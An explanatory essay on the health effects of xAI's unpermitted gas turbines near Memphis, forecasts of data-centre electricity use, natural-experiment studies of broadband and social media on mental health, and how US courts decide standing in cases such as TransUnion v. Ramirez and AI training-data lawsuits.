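xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, opened its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, in September 2024. It ran as many as 35 gas turbines there that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, said had no permits. It later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

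Measurements of air pollution around xAI's Memphis data centre were ambiguous. University of Memphis researchers calculated from the company's reported emissions that fine particles in the surrounding neighbourhoods would rise by about 1%, and satellite data showed no significant change (*Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, The Conversation). Chow (2025), in *Inside the Memphis Community Battling Elon Musk's xAI*, reported a separate satellite analysis by University of Tennessee researchers, in which average nitrogen dioxide rose by 3% but peak levels right around the site rose by 79%. Both results can be correct, since they concern different pollutants and an average can hide short periods of high pollution.

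The evidence about Colossus 2, the second data centre, is much better. Colossus 2 gets its power from turbines on trailers in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. By August 2026 xAI had 69 turbines there. Only 14 had selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water.

Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, compared satellite readings of nitrogen dioxide from 2026 with readings for the same days and hours in the two previous years, both within 5 km of the turbines and over similar land 10 to 20 km away. From April to July, the difference between the two areas grew by an amount equal to about 49% of the earlier average near the turbines. Regional weather or traffic would have affected both areas, so this design is much stronger than a simple before-and-after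 comparison. None of 655 other US urban locations showed such an unusual rise. The extra pollution also lay downwind of the turbines, and two nearby power plants would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to explain it.

About 116,000 people live in the polluted area, and 76% of them are Black. Two-thirds live in Tennessee, although Mississippi authorised the turbines. The nearest official nitrogen dioxide monitor that has recently been active is 25 km away.

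The satellites measured gas in a column of air, not illness, so Qiang and colleagues estimated deaths separately. They calculated the turbines' emissions from equipment lists and operating records, modelled how the resulting particles would form and drift, and applied death rates from earlier research on exposed adults. They estimated about 4.4 premature deaths a year. With death rates from a more recent study, the estimate nearly doubles to 8.5. Neither figure includes deaths from ozone or from particles that the turbines emit directly.

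Estimates of the emissions differ by a factor of four. Qiang and colleagues' inventory gives 216 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour from April to July. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, used the shape of the plume to estimate an average of 870 kg an hour after February. Part of the difference arises because they multiplied their Southaven result by 1.78, after finding that their method had underestimated emissions at seven power plants with instruments in their chimneys. Their uncorrected figure, 489 kg, is still more than twice the inventory's. If deaths rise in proportion to emissions, 870 kg an hour would mean about 18 deaths a year instead of four. Chimney instruments at Southaven would resolve most of the disagreement, but the authorisation for the temporary turbines does not require them.

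The deaths are inferred from the documented pollution. Nobody will be able to identify the victims, because a few extra deaths spread over several states would not stand out in death records.

Mississippi's environmental regulator and xAI maintain that the turbines need no air permit because they are mobile and temporary. The federal Environmental Protection Agency said in January 2026 that even temporary turbines need one if their emissions exceed certain thresholds. It later told Reuters that it was considering more flexible rules, according to *Pollution from Musk's unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities*. The US Justice Department tried to end an NAACP lawsuit, arguing that xAI's systems support military operations. A federal judge refused, and on 30 October 2026 she also rejected xAI's argument that the turbines were mobile sources, The Vanguard USA's *Judge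 keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* reports. She had not yet decided whether to order an interim halt. The company said in August that it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger, permitted plant, which could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. It has also been paying for an $80 million water recycling plant in Memphis, Fortune (2025) reported.

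### Projections for 2030

The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, roughly twice as much as in 2025 and around 3% of the world's electricity. It expects consumption in AI-focused centres to triple.

Smith and colleagues project 649 TWh for the United States alone, or 11.8% of the country's electricity, with a range from 521 to 843 TWh. The range is wide mostly because little is known about how AI servers run in practice. Raising the assumed idle power and workload from 20% to 30% for the servers that answer queries increases the total to 782 TWh.

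These two projections are hard to reconcile. The IEA projected that American consumption would rise by about 240 TWh between 2024 and 2030, which would take it to roughly 425 TWh. That is below even the lowest figure from Smith and colleagues, although the two groups nearly agree about 2024. The IEA published its American figure in 2025, so its age may explain part of the difference, but the IEA's world total has hardly changed since then. If Smith and colleagues are right about the United States, either the world total is too low or the rest of the world will build surprisingly little.

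Announced projects are a poor guide to which is right. Qiang and colleagues cite a count of 189 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in development to supply US data centres directly, while the IEA expects only 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centres worldwide by 2030. Forecasts in this field also have a poor record. One from 1999 greatly overstated the internet's future electricity use.

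### Savings elsewhere

Defenders of the technology argue that networks also replace journeys and paper. An ordinary car burns about a litre of petrol to travel 15 km. That litre contains around 9 kilowatt-hours of energy, as much as 30,000 of the chatbot questions in the example above use. A video call that replaces a drive across the city almost certainly saves energy.

But a video call saves energy on travel only if somebody would otherwise have made the trip. Many video calls replace phone calls or would otherwise not have happened. People who work from home may also move further from the office and drive more at weekends. Counting calls or unprinted pages therefore can't show how much energy networks save.

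The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI, such as running factories and power grids more efficiently, could save over 13 exajoules a year by 2035. That is about 3,600 TWh, or three times the electricity data centres would use that year in its central projection, though much of the saving would be fuel rather than electricity. The saving depends on companies overcoming barriers such as missing data and a shortage of skills. The IEA also estimates that economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, while the 13 exajoules equal about 3% of that demand. AI could therefore raise or lower energy demand overall, and even a net saving would not reduce the exhaust that families in Southaven breathe if the fuel is saved in another country.

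### Inherent or avoidable?

Data centres need electricity, but as with the fibre cable, most of the damage from each kilowatt-hour is avoidable. Southaven shows this unusually clearly because the servers do the same work whichever source powers them. In Qiang and colleagues' inventory, turbines emit about 0.46 kg of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour without SCR and 0.04 kg with it, while power stations that meet extra demand on the regional grid emit 0.18 kg. Fitting SCR to the turbines that lack it would prevent about 88% of the estimated deaths, and the permit for Colossus 1 already requires it on a model of turbine that also runs at Southaven.

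When Qiang and colleagues include sulphur dioxide and directly emitted particles, they find that the Southaven turbines do about as much damage to health as grid power, because some of the grid's electricity comes from coal. With SCR, the turbines would do less damage than the grid.

The turbines lack SCR mainly for financial reasons. On a new turbine, SCR prevents damage worth about 1.5 times its cost over 30 years, but only about 0.18 times its cost over a single year. A regulator who considers only the year a turbine spends at its site will conclude that SCR isn't worth the money, and so will the regulator at the next site. Moving the turbines somewhere less populated would help the neighbours, but half of the estimated deaths occur more than about 150 km away. The power source and its controls therefore matter more here than the site, whereas for water the site may matter most.

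## Experiments on internet access and social media

Testing whether the internet damages mental health requires a comparison as good as the one between near and distant air at Southaven. Such a comparison is harder to find because people choose how much time they spend online. A teenager may spend every evening on her phone because she is already lonely. If heavy users are unhappier than light users, that difference doesn't by itself show whether the heavy use or the unhappiness came first.

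Assigning internet access by lottery would solve the problem, because chance would decide who went online. No government would deny broadband to half its towns this way, but accidents of geography can sometimes make access close to random. Economists call this a natural experiment.

### Old telephone exchanges in Italy

ADSL, which carries fast internet over ordinary telephone lines, reached Italy in 1999. A town could get it only after an operator had linked the town by optical fibre to one of the larger telephone exchanges, and longer links cost more. Engineers had chosen these exchange sites for voice calls, long before the internet. Towns near an exchange tended to get broadband first. At the end of 2000, only 117 of about 8,100 municipalities had ADSL, and five years later about half did.

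Donati, Durante and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in the Net?*, combined this geography with the records of every Italian hospital. They counted the mental disorders that doctors diagnosed between 2001 and 2013 in patients born from 1974 to 1995. Because towns near an exchange differ from distant ones in many other ways, they tested whether the gap in diagnoses between the two changed once broadband arrived.

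The calculation has two steps. The researchers first found that each extra kilometre from a large exchange lowered ADSL coverage by about half a percentage point. They then attributed the matching change in diagnoses to broadband:

effect of full coverage = change in diagnoses per kilometre ÷ change in coverage per kilometre

If two towns were otherwise similar but one was 10 km further from its exchange, that town's coverage would be about 5 percentage points lower. The estimate for depression and anxiety in young men implies that its chance of having a case in a given year would also be about 1.84 percentage points lower. Dividing 1.84 by 0.05 gives an effect of about 37 percentage points for going from no coverage to full coverage.

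The method assumes that nothing else began to affect near and distant towns differently when broadband arrived. Permanent differences between the towns don't bias the estimate, because they were there before. But if diagnoses rose faster after 2001 in well-educated towns, for reasons unconnected with the internet, and these towns were also closer to exchanges, the estimate would wrongly count the rise as an effect of broadband. It would also magnify the error, so that an unrelated increase of 1 point in the nearer of our two towns would appear as 20 points of harm.

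Donati and colleagues tried to rule this out by adjusting for population, age structure, education, unemployment and several other characteristics. Their most convincing check uses towns that still had no ADSL in 2005. Distance did not significantly predict diagnoses there, as expected if it matters only through broadband, but it did in towns that had gained ADSL by then.

Some doubt remains because towns without ADSL in 2005 were probably small and had few cases, so the check could have missed a real problem. The main analysis also includes only one year before the rollout, 2001, so it cannot show whether near and distant towns had followed the same trend until then. The younger patients were 6 to 16 that year, and diagnoses among them would have become more common everywhere as they grew up.

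### How large was the Italian effect?

Broadband had no significant effect on diagnoses when all age groups were combined. Among people born between 1985 and 1995, however, it raised the chance that a municipality would have at least one case in a given year for several disorders. For young men, full coverage raised that chance by 37 percentage points for depression or anxiety and 26 points for drug abuse. For young women, the increases were 14 points for drug abuse and 26 points for eating disorders.

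Hospital cases of self-harm and attempted suicide also rose, by 8 points for young men and 5 for young women, and so did compulsory admissions. Patients and doctors learning to recognise these illnesses could explain the rise in diagnoses, but it would hardly explain these other increases.

Hospitals recorded at least one case of drug abuse among young women in about 5% of municipality-years (one municipality in one year). The estimated effect of full coverage is an increase of 14 percentage points, almost three times that average, which would raise a municipality's chance of having at least one case in a year to about 19%. A young woman's own risk is far smaller, because a single patient is enough for the whole municipality to count.

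The 37-point estimate for young men's depression looks too large to apply to the whole country. Average coverage was 65%, which would imply an increase of about 24 points in a typical municipality, but broadband can't have caused an increase that large when only 10% of municipality-years had any cases. Donati and colleagues reply that their method measures the effect only where distance determined when broadband arrived, and that those towns may have responded more strongly than others. That is possible, but it would mean that the estimate doesn't describe Italy as a whole.

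The peer-reviewed version, *Lost in the Net?* (Zejcirovic, Donati and colleagues, 2025), gives a much smaller overall estimate. It reports that broadband raised mental disorders in the younger group by 0.08 standard deviations, mainly among people who had it before the age of 20. (A standard deviation measures how widely results usually spread around their average.) The draft's estimate for young women's drug abuse was 0.66 standard deviations. The two figures cover different sets of diagnoses, but 0.08 is the better guide to the overall effect. Columbia Business School, where Donati teaches, describes the result as young people being over 20% more likely to go to hospital for a mental health problem in a given year, but doesn't give the baseline rate.

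### Fibre and teenagers' mental health

*High Speed Internet and the Widening Gender Gap in Adolescent Mental Health* (Arenas-Arroyo, Fernandez-Kranz and Nollenberger, 2022) studies the spread of optical fibre to homes in Spain between 2007 and 2019. The researchers used the number of fibre lines that companies had installed in each province to predict how many households used fibre, then compared the predictions with hospital records. By 2019, Málaga had 156 installed lines per 100 inhabitants and Lugo had 62. The researchers argue that such gaps were due more to the strategy of Telefónica, the largest operator, and to uneven subsidies than to differences in wealth or population density.

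This assumption is harder to accept than the Italian one, because Telefónica was choosing where to build while teenagers' mental health was getting worse. The company also had commercial reasons to care which provinces were changing.

The estimates also fell sharply between versions. In the 2023 draft, a one-standard-deviation increase in fibre use raised hospital cases of mental and behavioural disorders at ages 15 to 19 by 13.3%, and girls' self-harm and suicide attempts by 112.3%. The published version puts these increases at 2.94% and 13.5%, according to the summary in *El acceso a la banda ancha y la creciente brecha de género* (Fernández Kranz, 2025). Girls accounted for all of the overall rise. Their deaths from suicide or self-harm rose by an estimated 8.52%, though such deaths are so rare that the numbers vary widely from year to year. The researchers found no significant effect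 on hospital cases among boys or among adults aged 20 to 24.

Fibre broadband can't explain most of the rise in self-harm and attempted suicide among Spanish teenagers. Hospital diagnoses among girls aged 15 to 19 rose fivefold between 2012 and 2019. Fernández Kranz estimates that going from no fibre to full coverage would raise them by about 34.5%, which would turn 100 cases into about 135, whereas a fivefold rise would turn them into 500. Boys' diagnoses quadrupled over the same years, although fibre had no significant effect on them. The causes of the boys' increase may well explain much of the girls' increase too.

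*Broadband Internet Access and Adolescent Mental Health in the U.S.* (Churchill and Johnson, 2026) compared states as broadband spread between 2009 and 2019, using surveys of school pupils. An increase in access of one standard deviation was associated with a 9.3% to 16.5% increase in the number of adolescents reporting suicidal thoughts, especially among girls. If, hypothetically, 15 in 100 pupils reported such thoughts before the increase, 16.4 to 17.5 would report them after it. This comparison is probably less reliable than one between neighbouring towns, because states differ in so many ways.

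Researchers disagree about how the harm occurs. In Spain, girls with fibre broadband slept less, did less homework and spent less time with their families and friends, but didn't report more online bullying. Churchill and Johnson found more cyberbullying and body dissatisfaction among American girls, while boys became less likely to get enough sleep.

Uruguay's results are more mixed. Its state telephone company gave free fibre access to households with a fixed line, neighbourhood by neighbourhood in geographical order. *High-Speed Internet and Socioemotional Wellbeing in Uruguayan Youth*, by Colombo, Failache and Querejeta, compares surveys of people aged 15 to 24 from 2013 and 2018. Full access lowered the share who felt lonely by 9 percentage points and raised the share who felt worried by the same amount. Average access rose from 30% to 83% between the surveys, so the actual change was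 about 5 points in each case. Loneliness fell mostly among boys and under-18s, while worry rose in every group. Full access also raised the share who drank regularly by 15 points. Hospital records would miss most of these effects, so studies that rely on them may overlook both mild harm and mild benefit.

### Why other rollouts seem to help

Johnson and Persico, in *Broadband Internet Access, Economic Growth, and Wellbeing*, found that between 2000 and 2008 a 10% increase in the share of residents with broadband access reduced suicides in an American county by 1.01%. *Fact of the Week* (2024), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, gives the reduction as 0.11 deaths per county, or about one for every nine counties, which implies a base of about 11 suicides per county. Johnson and Persico attribute the reduction to better local economies, because poverty and unemployment also fell and the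 benefits were largest for people aged 25 to 64.

Internet access may benefit older people by giving them company. *Does High-Speed Internet Access Affect the Mental Health of Older Adults?* (Gawai, 2025) followed Americans aged 51 and over as fibre reached their neighbourhoods between 2010 and 2018. Symptoms of depression fell by 5.7%, and feelings of isolation and loneliness fell by more. Because the study followed the same people over time, happier people moving in can't explain the result. Older patients' physical health may improve as well. NBER's *Broadband Internet Access Improves Health Outcomes for Medicare Patients* describes a study in which readmissions after joint replacements fell by 5.7% as communities went from no broadband provider to four or more.

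But in Belgium, Guerrico and Tojerow (2025) found that fast internet increased disability claims for mental illness by 31%, or 54 claims per 100,000 people. This implies a rise from about 174 to 228 per 100,000. The harm fell mostly on knowledge workers and people who could do their jobs from home, and these groups gave up leisure for work.

| Where and when | Who | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2000–2008 | County residents, mainly aged 25–64 | Fewer suicides |
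| Italy, 2001–2013 | Born 1985–1995 | More hospital diagnoses |
| Italy, 2001–2013 | Born 1974–1984 | No increase |
| Spain, 2007–2019 | Aged 10–19 | More diagnoses in girls, no clear effect in boys |
| United States, 2009–2019 | School pupils | More suicidal thoughts |
| United States, 2010–2018 | Aged 51 and over | Fewer symptoms of depression |
| Uruguay, 2011–2018 | Aged 15–24 | Less loneliness, more worry |
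| Belgium | Working adults | More disability claims |

The date of the rollout can't fully explain why the results differ. Young Italians' mental health worsened in the same years that suicides fell in newly connected American counties, and American pupils' mental health worsened while that of their grandparents' generation improved. Rivalry between research groups is also an unlikely explanation, because Kathryn Johnson co-wrote both the American study that found fewer suicides and the one that found more suicidal thoughts.

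Age fits the pattern better. The Italian and Spanish studies each found harm to younger people but none to slightly older people who had the same technology in the same years. In Germany, *The effect of broadband Internet on the gender gap in mental health* (Golin, 2021) also found harm mainly to women aged 17 to 30. The exception is Belgium, where the claimants were adults with jobs.

How people use the internet may matter more than their age, which would also explain the results from Belgium. Older Italians were more likely to look up health advice, while younger ones went online for social networks, games, films and music. Among older Americans, only those who already kept in touch with family and friends online clearly benefited. Because age and use are so closely correlated, comparing age groups can't separate their effects. A better study would record what teenagers and adults in the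 same newly connected towns did online.

### From broadband to Facebook

Broadband studies, however well designed, can't show which websites caused harm. Facebook's early growth allows a narrower comparison because the site opened to American colleges at different times, starting in 2004. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used surveys to compare changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained Facebook with changes at colleges still waiting for it. They found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. They think this was mainly because students compared themselves unfavourably with others.

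Facebook didn't choose colleges at random, and selective ones tended to get it early. The study's design accounts for permanent differences between colleges, but the results could still be misleading if students at the early colleges were already getting worse faster. The study is good evidence that a social network can harm its users, but weaker evidence about today's video feeds, because Facebook in 2004 was a directory of profiles that students mostly read on computers.

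Deactivation experiments come closer to the ideal because researchers choose at random who stops using a platform. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, randomly assigned some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for about a month. These users spent more time with family and friends and reported a small improvement in wellbeing.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, ran two much larger experiments before the 2020 US election, with 35,000 participants according to PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out if Quitting Instagram Makes You Happier* (2025). One group left its platform for six weeks, while the comparison group left for only the first week. Because both groups had agreed to stop for at least a week, they were more alike than volunteers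 and refusers would be.

Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. If scores follow a bell curve, the Facebook effect would move someone from the 50th percentile to just above the 52nd. An experiment with two equal groups would need about 4,400 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. Many smaller trials that found no effect could therefore have missed one of this size.

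A break from social media benefited the average user only slightly, although PetaPixel presents it as a "simple but effective personal strategy". Part of the benefit may be imaginary, since participants knew that they had quit and may have expected to feel better.

On the other hand, a few weeks may be too short to undo the effects of years of use, and people who quit alone still live among people who haven't. A pupil who deletes Instagram may miss a party that her friends arrange there, but if the whole class deleted it, they would have to arrange the party some other way. The experiment only measures what happens when people quit alone.

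### Haidt and his critics

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are the main cause of the rise in teenage anxiety and depression since the early 2010s. He thinks a childhood spent on phones deprives children of sleep, attention and time with friends, and that social media harms girls more than boys. He wants children to wait until 16 before opening a social media account.

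Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, replied in *Nature* that the science doesn't support this. Most studies find small or inconsistent links between social media and mental health, and some of those links probably exist because unhappy teenagers go online more. She worries that blaming phones will distract from other causes of distress. Donati and colleagues list a 2020 review by Odgers and Michaeline Jensen among the research that found no clear evidence of harm.

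Haidt's main answer is that studies of individual users miss what happens when a whole generation moves online. A girl without a phone may still be lonely if everyone else at the bus stop is looking at one. Rollout studies partly address this objection, because whole towns and colleges go online together. These studies find harm, and most are newer than the 2020 review. They make it hard to argue that screen use and unhappiness are linked only because unhappy teenagers seek out screens.

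The experiments give less support to Haidt's claim about the main cause. The effect of a whole college joining Facebook (0.085) isn't much larger than the effect of individuals leaving it (0.060), although the studies measured different groups and outcomes. In Italy, the harm began before many people used social media and affected young men at least as much as young women, which suggests a broader cause than Instagram. In Spain, boys' diagnoses of self-harm quadrupled, but fibre broadband had no clear effect on them. Odgers has the better case so far on the size of the harm.

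If phones aren't the main cause, economic strain might be. Romer (2019) weighs screen use against the strain on American parents and young people since the 2008 financial crisis. The fall in suicides that Johnson and Persico found shows that economic conditions can matter a lot, at least for adults. But a financial crisis can't easily explain why girls' mental health worsened more than boys' in the same households, so economic strain probably isn't the whole explanation either.

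### Testing a ban

Since December 2025, Australian law has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. In principle, this is the test Haidt's argument requires, because friends lose their accounts together.

Australia's ban is hard to study as a natural experiment, however, because it began everywhere in the country on the same day. Researchers can't compare towns where it started earlier with towns where it started later. They could compare 15-year-olds with 16-year-olds, but the ban may also affect the 16-year-olds, whose younger friends have left the platforms. Comparing Australian teenagers with those in a similar country without a ban would avoid this problem, provided nothing else changed in only one of the two countries.

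Evasion also makes a ban harder to evaluate, because a child who lies about her age to keep using social media still counts as living under the ban. If an evaluation found no change in teenagers' mental health, social media could have been harmless, or too few children could have stopped using it. Researchers would need to measure social media use as well as mental health to tell which. Counting closed accounts isn't enough, since a child can open another one or watch videos without logging in. A survey of a few hundred pupils would also almost certainly miss an effect about the size of the one in the deactivation experiments.

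### Small averages and severe cases

An average improvement of 0.041 standard deviations could result from very different effects on individuals. Everyone who leaves Instagram might feel very slightly better. Or 98% might feel no different while 2% improve by about two standard deviations, which could be the difference between serious depression and an ordinary mood. Or 10% might improve by 0.8 standard deviations while the other 90%, who enjoyed the site, become a little less happy.

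A small increase in everyone's distress can noticeably raise the number of people who need treatment. Suppose that distress follows a bell curve and that teenagers need treatment once they are two standard deviations above the average. If social media raised everyone's distress by 0.06 standard deviations, the share beyond that point would rise from about 2.3% to about 2.6%. Hardly anybody would notice the change in themselves, but about 3,400 more teenagers in every million would need treatment.

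An experiment can't directly show which of these patterns is true, because each participant either quits or carries on, and researchers can't see how the same person would have fared otherwise. They can look for a clue in the spread of scores. If a few people suffer badly, the group that keeps its accounts should have more very low scores than the group that quits. But someone who can't bear to give up an app, even for money, is unlikely to join such an experiment.

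Dividing people into subgroups can help identify who is affected. Allcott and colleagues found that women under 25 drove the Instagram result and people over 35 drove the Facebook one. They call this analysis exploratory. Some subgroups will stand out by chance, which is a reason to repeat the analysis before relying on it. Each subgroup result is also an average, so most young women on Instagram may have felt little or no effect.

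A small average effect is therefore a poor argument against a particular girl's claim that Instagram made her ill. It doesn't support her claim either, because the same average could appear if nobody had suffered severely. To judge her case, we would need to know how healthy she was before she joined, what the app showed her and what else was going wrong in her life. Juries have faced these kinds of questions in cases against Meta and YouTube.

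## What courts accept as harm

A US federal court can hear a claim that an app made someone ill only if the plaintiff has standing, meaning a personal stake in the dispute. This requirement comes from Article III of the Constitution. The plaintiff must show an injury that is concrete, particular to them, and either actual or imminent. They must also show that the defendant probably caused the injury and that a court order would probably remedy it.

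"Concrete" is a legal term in the United States, and judges use it differently from other people. They can call an injury concrete even if nobody can see or measure it, and they can call an injury speculative even if it has probably already happened.

### Secret surveillance and a wrong zip code

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights activists challenged a law that widened the government's power to intercept foreigners' communications. Their work involved talking to people abroad whom the government might suspect. They claimed two injuries: the likelihood that the government would listen to their calls, and the money they were already spending to prevent it, for example by flying abroad to meet clients.

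The Supreme Court rejected both by five votes to four. The Court required a threatened injury to be "certainly impending", and this one would happen only if the government targeted the plaintiffs' contacts, used this law rather than another power, got a special court's approval, succeeded in intercepting communications, and picked up a conversation that included the plaintiffs. If each of these five events had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about 33%. The Court didn't calculate a probability, and it isn't clear that even 80% for the whole chain would have been enough. It dismissed the travel costs, reasoning that people can't create an injury by spending money to avoid a harm that isn't imminent.

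Because the programme was secret, the plaintiffs could not prove that the government was listening. Law professors Daniel Solove and Danielle Citron (2018) note in *Risk and Anxiety* that the plaintiffs had no definite way to find out until Edward Snowden's leaks a few months later. "Speculative" here meant unproven, and the lack of proof gave very little indication of how likely the surveillance was.

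The next case was about whether a false profile that had already been published had injured its subject. Spokeo, a website that compiles profiles of people, described Thomas Robins as a wealthy professional with a wife and children. All of this was false, and he claimed that it hurt his job prospects by making him look overqualified and unwilling to move. He sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets consumers claim damages for some violations without proving a financial loss.

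In 2016, the Supreme Court sent *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins* back because the lower court had asked only whether the injury was particular to Robins, not whether it was concrete. The vote was six to two, Fortune (2016) reported. Justice Samuel Alito gave an incorrect zip code as an example of an error that could hardly harm anyone. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, thought Robins's claims about jobs were already enough to show concrete harm, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court sends Spokeo misinformation suit back to 9th Circuit*. The lower court agreed with her in 2017.

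Whether an error in a database does harm depends on who uses the database and for what. Even a wrong zip code, Alito's example of an error unlikely to do harm, could cost a driver hundreds of dollars a year, because American car insurers often use zip codes to set prices.

### The 8,185 people on TransUnion's list

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in California with his wife and father-in-law to buy a car. The dealer ran a credit check, and a salesman told Ramirez that he was on a "terrorist list". His wife had to buy the car in her own name, and he later cancelled a trip to Mexico.

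TransUnion, one of the three big American credit agencies, sold an extra service that compared consumers' names with a Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The software compared only first and last names, not dates of birth, so it flagged thousands of law-abiding people, including Ramirez, because they shared a name with someone on the list.

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. Both sides agreed before the trial that TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to potential creditors between January and July 2011. It had not sent out reports on the other 6,332 in that period. A jury awarded each person the same amount. The awards totaled over $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to about $40 million.

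In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that only 1,853 people could claim damages for the false alerts, which TransUnion had sent to businesses and which said these people might be terrorists. The Court asked whether the injury had a "close relationship" to one that American courts had traditionally accepted, and found that theirs resembled defamation. Defamation requires someone other than the victim to receive the statement, and nobody had shown that this happened to the other 6,332 people. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared their files to an insulting letter that its author leaves in a desk drawer. At the appeal court's rate of about $4,900 a person, the ruling reduced the sum at stake from $40 million to about $9 million.

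The 6,332 also argued that they had been at risk. Kavanaugh compared them to a woman driving home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver, who can sue if he hits her but not if she gets home safely. A person who faces a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk can ask a court to prevent the harm, but the majority was persuaded that the risk alone does not justify damages. It left open whether fear of a known risk could itself count as an injury, but there was no evidence that the 6,332 had known about the alerts.

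The ruling fits the comparative definition of harm fairly well. If nobody ever saw a person's false alert and the person never heard of it, they are no worse off than if TransUnion had compared names properly. But many of the 6,332 probably don't fit that description. Their claims covered 46 months, and the agreement about who had received reports covered only seven. In those seven months, TransUnion sent out the reports of 22.6% of the class. If everyone had the same chance of having their report sent out in any other seven months, TransUnion would have sent out about three-quarters of the remaining reports during the other 39 months. Every class member had asked for a copy of their file during the seven months, which people tend to do when they are about to borrow, so the true share was probably lower, though very unlikely to be zero.

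Kavanaugh called this a serious argument but rejected it because it did not show that TransUnion had sent out any particular number of the reports. The plaintiffs' lawyers could have contacted people and asked. Requiring such proof is reasonable when deciding whom to pay, but it means that a court may find "no concrete harm" even though hundreds of people may have been harmed, because no one proved which ones.

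Justice Clarence Thomas, who dissented, asked what percentage would be enough if nearly 25% in seven months was not. Justice Elena Kagan asked why it was speculative that a company in the business of selling credit reports would sell one. Thomas also pointed out that state courts don't have to follow the federal rules on standing, even when they apply federal law. The 6,332 people might have had a claim in state court on the same facts.

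### Stolen data and the fear of fraud

When hackers steal a company's customer records, they create the same kind of risk that TransUnion's files did, except that a criminal already has the information. Before the TransUnion ruling, Solove and Citron found that most courts dismissed data breach lawsuits because the customers had not yet lost anything. In one case, thieves obtained the financial details of 96,000 customers of a shoe retailer, but the court objected that the plaintiff merely might become a victim at some indefinite time.

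Federal appeal courts have reached opposite conclusions about data breaches from similar facts. In *Reilly v. Ceridian*, a court in Philadelphia held that a harm was too speculative if it depended on what an unknown hacker did next. In *Remijas v. Neiman Marcus*, a court in Chicago let customers' claims proceed, reasoning that hackers presumably steal customers' details to use them, sooner or later, for fraud.

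Solove and Citron argue that risk and anxiety are present injuries. A customer whose social security number is for sale may put off applying for a mortgage, in case a thief has already ruined her credit record. She may also sleep badly. Courts routinely compensate people for distress when somebody publishes intimate pictures of them, and a jury awarded the wrestler Hulk Hogan $115 million over a sex video. Solove and Citron question why anxiety about a stolen social security number should not be compensated too.

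Their argument about risk is persuasive in one respect. In a hypothetical breach that gives each of 96,000 customers a 2% chance of losing $3,000, the expected loss is $60 each, or nearly $5.8 million in total. The careless company would budget for a risk like that. Under Kavanaugh's rule, victims can sue once they lose money, but by then they may not know which of several breaches the thief used. The company would then avoid paying, even though it almost certainly caused somebody a loss.

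Paying customers for risk also causes problems. If every customer receives $60 now, the 1,920 who later lose $3,000 each are still $2,940 short, and if they can sue again, the company pays twice. Anxiety is even harder to use as a measure, because customers become anxious when they learn of the breach, so making companies pay for anxiety would reward those that hide breaches. Paying for credit monitoring, or for the hours people spend changing accounts, avoids most of these problems.

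The TransUnion ruling hasn't ended the disagreement. In 2022 the Philadelphia court that decided *Reilly* let a drug company's former employee sue after a ransomware gang posted her data on the dark web. Nobody had yet used the data for fraud, but the risk was substantial, and she had already suffered distress and spent money on precautions.

In *Privacy Harms* (2021), Citron and Solove go further and argue that many privacy cases should not require proof of harm, because harm has little to do with the purpose of the lawsuit. If the purpose is to make companies careful, the company's carelessness matters more than whether the plaintiff lost money. This seems a better argument than stretching "harm" to cover every risk, because it lets a court punish carelessness without claiming to know who suffered from it.

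### Lawsuits over AI training data

AI developers copy large amounts of text and code to train their models, and judges have disagreed about whether this harms the people who wrote it if the models never reproduce their work. Programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot, a coding assistant trained on public code, which they said reproduced their work without the credit that its licences require. In 2023 a federal judge in California ruled that they couldn't claim damages for this because they hadn't shown Copilot reproducing their own code, though the risk that it would was enough for them to seek an injunction. Some of the programmers then produced examples of Copilot's output that matched their code, and in 2024 the judge let them claim damages as well. The Supreme Court had drawn almost the same line in TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), where 1,853 people could claim damages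 because a credit bureau had sent misleading reports about them to third parties, but another 6,332 could not because the bureau had kept the misleading information in its own files.

Whether a court accepts a harm can depend on which historical injury the judge compares it to, as two cases from the same New York courthouse show. The news sites Raw Story and AlterNet sued OpenAI, alleging that it had stripped authors' names and copyright notices from their articles before training ChatGPT on them. In November 2024 Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the case under the TransUnion ruling, because nobody outside OpenAI had seen the stripped copies and she thought it unlikely that ChatGPT would reproduce one of the articles. Three months later Judge Jed Rakoff allowed The Intercept to pursue a very similar claim. He compared the injury to copyright infringement, which interferes with an author's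 property whether or not anyone else sees the copy.

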